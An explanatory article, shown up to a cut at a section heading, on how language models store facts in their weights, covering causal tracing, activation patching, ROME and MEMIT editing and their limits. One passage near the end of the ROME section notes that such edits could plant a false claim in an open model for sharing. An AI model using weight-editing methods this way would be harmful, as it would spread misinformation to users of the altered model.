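# Where language models store factual knowledge in their weights, and how it passes between models

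## How a language model turns its weights into an answer

A large language model, the kind of neural network that chatbots run on, takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Given the words "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a good model will continue with "German" without using a web search or database. The example comes from *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026). The word "German" isn't in the prompt, so whatever links Merkel to the language must be in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A small model can have hundreds of millions of weights, and larger ones have billions. Where a fact is stored among these weights, and whether anyone can find it, matters to people who want to correct a model's wrong answer, update an old one, delete personal information or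 shrink the model without losing what it can answer.

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Angela Merkel, mother tongue, German). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object. This is a simplification, because some facts change over time, such as who is president of France. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) therefore treats recall as a choice among competing answers, with a date in the prompt determining which one is right.

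A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model has stored the triple. The model could infer "German" from the name "Angela Merkel" alone. Even with no information about the person, it could still name a language. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that a simplified model goes through a stage in training when its answers depend on the relation but not the subject.

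### From prompt to next word

Nearly all of the models in question are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Say that the Merkel prompt gives seven, one per word. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and sends the seven vectors through a stack of layers. No layer replaces a vector. It adds to it, as in the formula that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give for the vector h at position i after layer l:

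hᵢ(l) = hᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l) + mᵢ(l)

Here a is the contribution of the layer's attention part, and m is the contribution of its feed-forward part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The running sum at each position is called the residual stream.

Attention moves information between positions. At the word "is", an attention head (each layer has many) scores every position so far, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and adds in transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, weighted by their shares. Attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so the vector at "Merkel" can take in "mother tongue", which came earlier, but nothing from "is". If the prompt had been "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the vector at "Merkel" would have carried nothing about the question. The MLP works on each position separately.

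After the last layer, the model uses the vector at "is" to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the vocabulary held only German, English and French, with scores of 5, 3 and 2, the probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%.

Hochman and colleagues summarise earlier work on how models answer factual prompts as three steps. Early attention layers gather the parts of a person's name at its last token, so that the vector at "Merkel" represents Angela Merkel and not just any Merkel. MLPs then add attributes of the person to that vector. Finally, attention at the end of the prompt picks out the attribute that answers the question. This account is a useful first approximation, and a later case examines how well it holds for a single fact.

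All the vectors along the way are activations, which the model computes afresh for each prompt and then discards. The weights are the same for every prompt. In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) compares weights to beliefs that a person holds as standing dispositions, and activations to beliefs that the person has in mind right now. For example, a person can believe that Michael Jordan played basketball even while asleep, without having the thought in mind.

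Three kinds of training change the weights. Pre-training uses a very large body of text to adjust them so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher.

### The MLP as a memory

MLPs hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, which makes them the obvious place to look for facts. An MLP consists of two weight matrices with a simple non-linear step between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed how to read it one neuron at a time. Apart from some constant terms, its output for an incoming vector x is

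MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each neuron i has a key kᵢ, which comes from the first matrix, and a value vᵢ, which comes from the second. The product x · kᵢ measures how strongly x points in the direction of the key. Applying the function f to this product gives a single number, the neuron's activation. The function is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The MLP multiplies each value by its neuron's activation and adds up the results. For example, a neuron's key might match the vector at "Merkel", and its value might raise the score of "German". Attention also has "keys" and "values", but they are unrelated to these.

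Geva and colleagues studied individual neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They picked 10 neurons at random from each layer, collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text that ends in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, they had more to do with meaning. One neuron, for example, responded to passages about television shows.

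The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top word matched the one that followed in the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers they matched at most 3.5% of the time, still far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

A layer's output usually depends on many neurons together. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron in it. The study therefore supports the view that neurons detect patterns and that each has a weak influence on the next word, which combines with the influence of the others. It did not test facts like Merkel's mother tongue, and people who cite it as evidence that each neuron stores a fact go beyond its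 findings.

Beckmann points out that any matrix multiplication can be read as recall, where an input calls up stored numbers, or as combination, where many inputs together make up one output. The arithmetic is the same either way, so being able to write an MLP as a memory does not show that it works as one, and it takes experiments to find out whether it does.

In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues built MLPs that only mapped keys to values, such as France to Paris. A one-layer transformer learned to use them. When the researchers swapped in an MLP with a different set of facts, the transformer gave the new facts with no further training. But they first had to remove the path around the MLP and freeze part of the attention weights, so that the transformer could not store the facts elsewhere. This was a reasonable precaution, because Nichani and colleagues proved that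 attention weights alone can hold all the facts of a simple recall task if there are enough weights. So a transformer can store facts in its MLPs, but its architecture doesn't require it to store them only there.

### A small memory, and what happens when it fills up

Meng and colleagues treat the MLP's second matrix as a single linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. In this view, the key is the pattern of activity across all the neurons, and each fact is spread over many weights.

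Let each person have a key of two numbers: (1, 0) for Merkel and (0, 1) for Bill Gates. Let the output be three scores, for German, English and French in that order, so that the value for German is (1, 0, 0) and the value for English is (0, 1, 0). To store a fact, multiply every number in its value by every number in its key, which gives a small grid of products, written v kᵀ. The memory is the sum of the grids:

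W = Σ v kᵀ

With the two facts stored, W has the rows (1, 0) for German, (0, 1) for English and (0, 0) for French. Multiplying W by a person's key looks that person up. Merkel's key returns (1, 0, 0), which is 1 for German and 0 for the other two. The lookup is exact because the two keys are perpendicular. Their dot product is zero, so neither fact affects the other's lookup.

But a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, and the third person has to share. Give Emmanuel Macron the key (0.7, 0.7) and store French for him. The French row becomes (0.7, 0.7). Macron's own key now returns 0.7 for German, 0.7 for English and 0.98 for French, so the right answer wins, by a modest margin. Merkel's key, which used to return a clean result, now returns 0.7 for French as well. Then add Victor Hugo, another French speaker, with the key (0.7, −0.7). This is what happens to Merkel:

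| Facts in the memory | German | English | French | Answer for Merkel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel, Gates | 1 | 0 | 0 | German |
| Merkel, Gates, Macron | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | German |
| Merkel, Gates, Macron, Hugo | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | French |

Overlap between keys is called interference. Here it produced a false answer about Merkel, even though nobody changed the German row, because two weak signals for the same wrong word added up to more than the signal for the correct one.

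A non-linear step can fix this. Suppose each of the four people gets their own neuron, which subtracts 0.75 from its match with the incoming key and sets anything negative to zero. For Merkel, the four matches are 1, 0, 0.7 and 0.7. After the subtraction, only her neuron is active, at 0.25, so the output is German alone. The outputs for the other three people are also correct, but this method needs one neuron for every fact.

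Real models seem to limit the harm from interference between features, meaning properties of the input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress several features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest, as long as the features were often present together. When each feature was rare, the network fitted in more of them by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Rare features seldom occur together, so the interference seldom does any harm. Superposition also explains why many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

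Large models have far more room than the plane in the example. In 4,096 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically have a product of about 0.016 in size, compared with 0.7 for Merkel and Macron. Nichani and colleagues showed that a matrix with d rows and d columns can store only d associations when the keys are perpendicular, but close to d² when the keys are random and each has its own answer. The two French speakers above show why the last condition matters. Experiments with synthetic biographies are a far better way than this kind of theory to measure how many facts trained models actually store in their weights.

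Superposition makes it hard to read facts directly off the weights. In the full memory above, the weight from Merkel's direction to French is 1.4, larger than the one to German, even though no stored fact about Merkel produced it. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal and preliminary note, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such by-products interference weights and argue that they are a serious obstacle to understanding whole models. Ignoring the small weights doesn't solve the problem, because genuine and accidental weights overlap in size. Beckmann is less concerned, and answers that the associations are still in the weights, but between directions rather than individual neurons. That seems right, but anyone reading the weights would still have to find those directions.

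### Patching, and three meanings of "where"

Activation patching is the standard tool for finding out which activations matter, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how to do it. Researchers run the model on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is" and save its activations. They then run it on the Merkel prompt, replace one activation with the corresponding saved one, and see whether the answer moves from German towards English. Because both prompts ask for a mother tongue, the test identifies the parts of the model that depend on the person rather than those that only make the answer a language.

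One can also go the other way and put a Merkel activation into the Gates run. The first version tests whether the model needs the original activation to keep its answer, the second whether that activation is enough to bring the answer back. These can disagree. If two parts of the model could each supply "German", spoiling one of them changes nothing. Causal tracing, which the next case uses, is a variant that spoils the subject with random noise. And patching one place at a time has a general limit: it usually cannot show whether an effect would survive a change somewhere else in the model, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) argue in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*

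The question of where a fact is in a model is ambiguous. It can mean which weights hold the fact, at what point the model reads it out, or which weights someone could change to alter the answer.

Suppose an early MLP in a model contains the two-fact memory. At the word "Merkel", it writes German into the residual stream with strength 1. A few layers later, an attention head copies this to "is", and the model answers "German". The head reads the fact out but stores nothing about Merkel, and would copy English for Gates in the same way. Someone then adds a neuron to an MLP between the two, with a key that matches Merkel and a value of French with strength 2. The head copies both values, and the model answers "French" because French has twice the strength of German. The edit worked even though it was made in a layer that neither held the original fact nor read it out. The early MLP still holds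 that fact, so removing the added neuron makes the model answer "German" again.

Patching alone would not show where the fact is stored. If you overwrite the head's output with the one from the Gates run, the answer changes to English, so the head appears to store the fact. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In that circuit, restoring the output of a single late neuron restores the answer, because that output already contains everything the earlier parts contributed.

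Something similar seems to happen in real models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that they could change a model's answer by editing layers other than the ones where causal tracing had located the fact. There are only tentative explanations so far. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, while Hochman and colleagues suggest instead that the edit works because it affects a stage the computation has to pass through.

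Any claim about where a fact is stored therefore has to be judged by the kind of evidence behind it. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict the object from a model's activations, can show that the information is present at some point, but the model may not use it there. Patching shows that an activation affects the answer. A successful edit shows that changing certain weights changes the answer, but not whether those weights held the fact before.

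Which of these matters depends on the goal. A company whose chatbot gets a person's birthplace wrong needs an edit that corrects the answer, and may not care where the old one was stored. A company that must delete a person's data before publishing the weights has a harder task, because an edit like the extra neuron above would leave the data in place.

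## Causal tracing and the ROME edit: making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome

In 2022, Meng and colleagues changed one matrix inside a language model, and the model began to write about the Eiffel Tower as if it stood in Rome. When they asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, or what sights were nearby, the model's answers fitted Rome. They had chosen the matrix by looking for the part of the model that matters most when it recalls a fact, and they took the success of the edit as evidence that this part stores the fact. Much of the later research on editing either builds on their method or disputes that inference.

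### Tracing a fact with noise

Causal tracing runs a model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of normal token vectors. The model can still tell that the prompt is about a downtown, but it has lost much of the information about which one.
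3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation then continues from there.

The indirect effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. In an example from Hase and colleagues, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring one vector brought it back to 40%, the indirect effect would be 39.9 percentage points.

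Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. When they restored single vectors, two places stood out. One was the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, as expected, since the model computes its answer there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring that token's vector at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the drop caused by the noise.

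They then restored only the MLP contributions, or only the attention contributions, at the last subject token. Restoring a single layer's contribution had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. Restoring the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention recovered 1.6. They also restored a vector in a low layer while holding the MLPs above it at their corrupted outputs. The vector then lost its effect, so it must have been working through those MLPs.

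This result has held up well. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same site in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, and in two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models.

But ten layers out of 48 is only a rough location, and individual prompts differ a good deal from the average. When GPT-2 XL gives the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the important token is "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". When it gives the place where Madame de Montesson died, the important token is "Madame", which suggests that the model is guessing from a French title.

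Meng and colleagues proposed, based on these traces, that the MLPs in the middle layers supply what the model has memorised about the subject. They also conjectured that any one of these MLPs could store any fact equally well.

### Writing a fact into one matrix

To test the proposal, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats W, the second matrix of an MLP, as the kind of linear memory described earlier, which maps keys to values, and adds one new key-value pair.

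The new key, k′, stands for the subject. It is the activity of the MLP's neurons at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over 50 short random prefixes so that it doesn't depend much on the preceding text.

The new value, v′, is an MLP output that makes the model answer "Rome". At this stage, the weights stay fixed while gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the output to make "Rome" more probable. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

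What remains is to fit the pair into W while disturbing the other memories as little as possible. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the existing keys, and V the matrix of their values. ROME assumes that W is already the best fit to them in the least-squares sense, which means that

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edited matrix W′ should have the smallest squared error on the old pairs that is possible while returning the new value exactly, W′k′ = v′. Adding this condition with a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, gives

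W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk′ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk′ᵀ. Therefore

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, with Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / ((C⁻¹k′)ᵀk′)

The numerator is the difference between the output the editor wants and the output W gives now. C is the (uncentred) covariance of the keys, which measures how strongly each pair of neurons are active together. Nobody has a list of the keys in a trained model, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from the neurons' activity on Wikipedia text. The update is called "rank one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

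ROME uses the covariance C to limit interference with other memories. Suppose the small memory from before, with the keys (1, 0) for Merkel, (0, 1) for Gates and (0.7, 0.7) for Macron, is edited to change Merkel's language to French. The obvious method is to multiply the gap by Merkel's own key. This applies the full change to Merkel, none to Gates and 70% to Macron, whose key overlaps with Merkel's. For these three keys, C has the rows (1.49, 0.49) and (0.49, 1.49), and ROME's formula multiplies the gap by (1, −0.33) instead of (1, 0). Merkel still gets the full change, but Macron gets only 47% of it and Gates gets −33%. The sum of the squared disturbances to Macron and Gates falls from 0.49 to 0.33. ROME minimizes this sum, partly by disturbing memories that the simpler method would leave unchanged.

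### What the scores measure

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, to test such edits. Each record has a false statement to insert. A model normally gives these statements a low probability, so a successful edit can't just bring out an association already stored in the weights. Each record also has reworded prompts and prompts about "neighbours", which are other subjects with the same original object. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, the neighbours could include the Louvre, which is also in Paris.

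The scores for GPT-2 XL come from 7,500 records, edited one at a time:

| | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the new object is more probable than the true one on the prompt used for the edit. The paraphrase score is the same percentage for reworded prompts. Specificity is the percentage of prompts about neighbours for which the true object is still more probable than the new one. ROME's specificity of 75.4 is better than it looks, because the unedited model scores only 78.1. Ordinary fine-tuning generalises fairly well to other wordings, but it also makes the model place many other Paris landmarks in Rome.

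These are lenient tests, since they compare the probabilities of just two words, neither of which the model has to generate. The size of the gap is more informative. After a ROME edit, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt and 62.7 on reworded ones. In free text, after an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote about his work with "a fellow physician", while the physicist Robert Millikan's field didn't change. Volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the inserted fact than text from capped fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

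CounterFact has another weakness, which was noticed later. Park and Jo found that 98% of its new objects are a single token for Llama-3, so it would have missed a failure in diffusion models. Edits to these models worked for one-token answers but got much worse as the answer grew longer, because the edit had prepared the model only for a fully masked answer, not a partly filled one.

### From a successful edit to a place of storage

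The argument of Meng and colleagues can be written as a series of steps:

1. Restoring the output of the middle MLPs at the last subject token brings back much of the right answer.
2. So these MLPs supply the fact when the model answers.
3. Changing the weights of one of them changes the fact, also in other wordings, and leaves similar subjects mostly alone.
4. Edits work best at the token and layers where tracing finds the strongest effects.
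5. So these MLPs store the fact.

Tracing measures activations, and a successful edit can override a fact that the model stores elsewhere, as the example of the added neuron showed, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth step. Meng and colleagues supported that step by making edits at many tokens and layers. Edits generalised best at the last subject token and around layer 18, close to the peak of the traces. But this compares two averages over many facts. If traces show where a particular fact is, then at layer 6 a fact with a strong trace there should be easier to edit than a fact whose trace is strongest at layer 18.

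Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a layer as the share of the lost probability that restoring the MLPs around that layer recovered. They then edited the fact with ROME at the same layer and measured how much the probability of the false answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

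At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside the usual editing range of layers 4 to 9, but editing inside that range still changed them. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

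ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so most of that 94.7% presumably reflects the last layer's poor scores, and tracing had little left to predict. The fourth step still fails, because Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored edits on reworded prompts and on neighbours, and when they used GPT-2 XL or another dataset. They also tried other kinds of edit, including making the model less likely to give the true answer, where knowing the location should help if it ever does. Across all of these tests, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation. The link was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is very close to what tracing does.

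So the fourth step doesn't hold for individual facts, and causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. The tracing results are still correct, since restoring those MLP outputs does bring the answer back. The choice of token is also supported, at least on average, because edits work better at the last subject token than elsewhere. Hase and colleagues conclude that researchers are answering different questions when they trace a fact and when they edit it. Their evidence comes from short English prompts and two models that are small by today's standards.

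### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Meng and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply, though Hase and colleagues thank Meng and Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions with them. Kowshik and Feucht (2024) accept the criticism in *Factual Association*, course notes from Bau's group, and describe recall as involving many parameters and layers. The original conjecture that any middle MLP could hold any fact already implied that edits should work in many layers. But if the conjecture is true, a successful edit in one layer can't show that the model had used that layer for the fact, which weakens the argument the conjecture was part of.

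*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the most detailed explanation of how patching can change a model's answer through a path the model wasn't using. An MLP usually has far more neurons than its output has dimensions. In a small GPT-2 model, 3,072 neurons feed into 768 output dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the directions in the neurons' activity have no effect on the output. Activity along one of these directions can still differ between "Eiffel Tower" and "Colosseum". A second direction might be able to push the answer towards Rome, but activity along it is normally the same for both. If you patch along a mixture of the two, the difference along the first direction changes the activity along the second, and the answer changes.

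Makelov and colleagues found such mixtures for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along them changed the answer, but replacing the MLP's whole activation had a negligible effect, which suggests that the MLP contributed little to the answer. They then showed that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 closely resemble these patches. Removing the silent part eliminated almost all of the edit's effect. On this account, an edit can work in any MLP whose neurons distinguish the subject and whose output can reach the part of the model that reads out the answer. Nearly every MLP between the subject and the answer meets these conditions, whatever it stores. Hochman and colleagues offer another explanation, discussed with the Merkel case, based on the smallest set of computations sufficient for an answer.

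*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (ICLR Blogposts) reports a similar result outside factual recall. Researchers tried to make a model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Heads picked by a probe did much better than random ones with a simple edit, but random heads were often just as good with the best edit they could find, so the apparent localization had come from using a weak edit.

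One recent experiment seems to contradict this, but its results are less clear than its conclusion suggests. Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, traced and edited facts in a model that takes spoken questions, and concluded that layers with stronger traces also gave better edits. However, they compared only the three layers with the strongest traces in each setting. In the language part of the model, at the last word of the subject, the top-ranked of these layers gave the worst edits (a score of 56.5) and the third-ranked gave the best (63.9). Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing overlap only partly with the traced ones, and they choose layers by trying them out.

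### Thousands of edits

ROME was made for one fact at a time. *But is it really in Rome?*, an informal investigation of the method posted on the forum LessWrong, puts its limit at about ten edits before the model gets worse. Meng and several colleagues followed it with MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several neighbouring MLPs and can insert thousands of facts in one batch. It no longer requires every new value to be exact. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write its goal in a general form, as finding the change Δ that minimises

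λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

Here K₁ and V₁ are the new keys and values, K₀ and V₀ are the old ones, and the two λs set how much each group matters. If λ₁ grows without limit, the new facts must be stored exactly, as in ROME. If λ₂ grows without limit, the old outputs can't change at all. A later method called AlphaEdit uses this idea, allowing only edits that leave the old keys' outputs unchanged. This works as long as the old keys leave some directions free. In the small memory above, the keys for Merkel and Gates span the whole plane, so AlphaEdit couldn't change anything.

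A company that corrects errors as users report them has to make edits one after another, which is much harder than making them all in one batch. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. When the edits were made in sequence, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit had failed by about 2,000 edits, with steep drops in the success of the edits and in the model's performance on a simple test of classifying a sentence's sentiment. The same number of edits made in a single batch still worked.

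Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to growth in the total change to the weights. MEMIT's sequential updates ignore earlier ones, so in the worst case the total grows in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit also protects the keys of earlier edits, which leaves less room for each new edit, so its worst case grows only logarithmically. Liu and colleagues' own update uses one stored matrix to readjust the earlier edits each time. It therefore produces the same weights as making all the edits at once, apart from rounding errors, and its worst case doesn't grow with the number of edits. These worst cases are upper limits, so they are consistent with the order in which the methods fail but don't prove that this growth is the cause.

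Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, study the direction of the weight changes as well as their size. They link a model's general abilities to the directions that each weight matrix amplifies most, and find that repeated edits gradually disrupt them. Protecting these directions preserved much of the model's ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

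However, short facts about separate subjects are easier to edit than free text or several facts about one person. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that two earlier methods reduced Qwen2.5-7B's scores on three language tests to almost zero after 100 free-text edits, while its own method kept them near the original for 500. Several facts about one person are hard to edit because ROME's key identifies the subject and not the relation, so new facts about Merkel's birthplace, job and mother tongue all have to share a key. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) addresses this problem, but its method's overall score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3% after 20 sequential edits to 59.2% after 40.

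### The tower that is still in Paris

Even a single clean edit leaves the model inconsistent. *But is it really in Rome?* reports that when the prompt doesn't contain the words "Eiffel Tower", the edited model still talks about the Colosseum when asked about Rome and still places the tower in Paris when asked about Paris. Another edit made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, but the model still answered "French" when the prompt described her through one of her films instead of naming her.

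This follows from how ROME works. The new value comes out only when the neurons' activity resembles the new key, and the key comes from the subject's name. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and its reverse need separate edits, and they discussed these limits in an interview after the post's author raised them. It is also hard to predict where an edit will spread. Editing what a model says cheese is made from did not change its answers about "fromage", but sometimes changed its answers about cheddar or gouda. In another project, which the post cites, someone edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre before asking where Barack Obama was from, the model answered "Rome".

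Better methods can fix only part of this, because a single fact doesn't determine what else should change. The triple (Eiffel Tower, location, Rome) doesn't specify whether someone moved the tower to Rome or Gustave Eiffel built it there, or whether the Paris skyline now has a gap. A person who corrects a real error can usually answer such questions.

One response is to train the model on more than the triple. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) introduces each new fact in a story and trains the model on questions that require several steps of reasoning from it. The model did better than the baselines on implied facts and lost nothing on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When the researchers taught it five batches in a row, it forgot a little of the earlier batches. This method is closer to ordinary training than to changing one matrix,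 and it doesn't depend on knowing where the old fact is stored.

No AI company appears to have said publicly that it corrects deployed models with ROME or its successors. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update large ones. A company can instead supply current documents along with the user's question. Chung and colleagues point out that this takes storage and computing time but doesn't change the weights. A company could also use a model that keeps some of its knowledge in a separate table. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports that 5,000 consecutive edits to such a table lowered the average score on general tasks by less than 4%. ROME as it stands may be more useful to someone who wants to plant a false claim in an open model and share the result, since that requires only a few convincing answers. Meng and colleagues warned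 that their method could help to spread misinformation.

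## Tracing one fact layer by layer: Angela Merkel's mother tongue

Hochman and colleagues studied how an unedited model gets from "Angela Merkel" to "German", which ROME's edits don't show. They looked for a minimal set of layers that could process Merkel's name and still let the model answer correctly. The model usually needed several layers, and for most facts a different, deeper set also worked. They built on the three-step account of recall, which comes mainly from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023).

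### How the name and the question meet

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly. To see when information reaches the last token, they stopped that token from attending to chosen earlier ones. They blocked attention in several neighbouring layers at once, because information that can't pass in one layer may pass in the next. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens cut it by 35% to 45%, when the block was in lower layers. So information about the question reaches the last token before information about the subject, whichever of the two comes first in the prompt.

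They then took the vector at the subject's last token, turned it into a ranking of words as if the model had stopped at that layer, and counted how many of the top 50 appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper layers, close to half did. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's top words included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Removing the contributions of ten consecutive early MLPs cut the share of matching words by about 88%, while removing attention cut it by less than 30%. This is the main evidence for enrichment, the step in which early MLPs add many facts about a subject to its vector. It may not hold for every kind of model, since *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen models rely more on attention than on MLPs for their facts.

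The last step is extraction. In 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 XL made a contribution at the last token whose top-ranked word was the final answer. That word had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was doing more than copying the top-ranked word. In 30% of these extractions (39% in GPT-J), the weights of a single head seemed to link the subject's name to the answer. Some heads may therefore store part of a fact as well as retrieve it, although this way of reading a head's weights is approximate.

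Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested the order of the steps in four other models by moving the last token's vector from one prompt to another. When a prompt asking for the capital of France received the vector from a prompt asking for the language of Japan, the usual result in the middle layers was "French". The vector already carried the relation (language) but not yet the country (Japan). In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the relation started to control the answer at layer 10 and the country only at layer 20. The information about the country was present much earlier at the country's own token, where swapping vectors changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases from the earliest layers.

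### An answer that adds up

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that extraction is less exact than looking up one entry in a table. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could estimate how much each attention head and MLP directly raised each word's score, and split a head's contribution by the tokens it came from. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion weights, and 106 handwritten prompts.

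For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads read from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of related words, such as "Italy" and "Rome", whatever the question is. For example, one head raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks which country he is from. Other heads read from "country" and raise the scores of many country names, without favoring Italy. The MLPs at the last token do much the same, and some heads combine both roles. "Italy" scores highest because both the subject and the relation raise its score.

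Suppose that the heads that attend to Merkel's name add 2 to the scores of "German", "Berlin" and "chancellor", and that the heads that attend to "mother tongue" add 2 to "German", "French" and "English". If these five words were the whole vocabulary, either group alone would give each of its three words a probability of about 31%. Together they give "German" a score of 4 and each of the other words a score of 2, which makes the probability of "German" 65%. If every contribution were twice as large, it would be 93%. A model can therefore predict the right word even when many heads also slightly raise the scores of wrong ones. Traces of these contributions remain in real outputs. Among the words that Chughtai and colleagues checked for the Colosseum, "Italy" scored highest, followed by "Albania" and "Rome".

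Their sample was small, they didn't measure how much each group of heads matters, and they admit that the line between the groups is somewhat arbitrary. Heads also change roles during training. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed OLMo-7B and found that MLPs kept their roles better than attention heads did. They compared the heads that served only one particular answer after 838 billion tokens of training with those that did so in the finished model, after 2.7 trillion. The overlap was just 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

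If an answer is a sum of contributions, patching between Merkel and Gates shows only some of them, because it leaves out whatever makes languages in general more likely as answers. The paths that Hochman and colleagues looked for therefore show how the model processes the name, but not everything that contributes to the answer.

### Locking and isolating the name

Hochman and colleagues use two operations, both of which act on whole layers at the tokens of the name.

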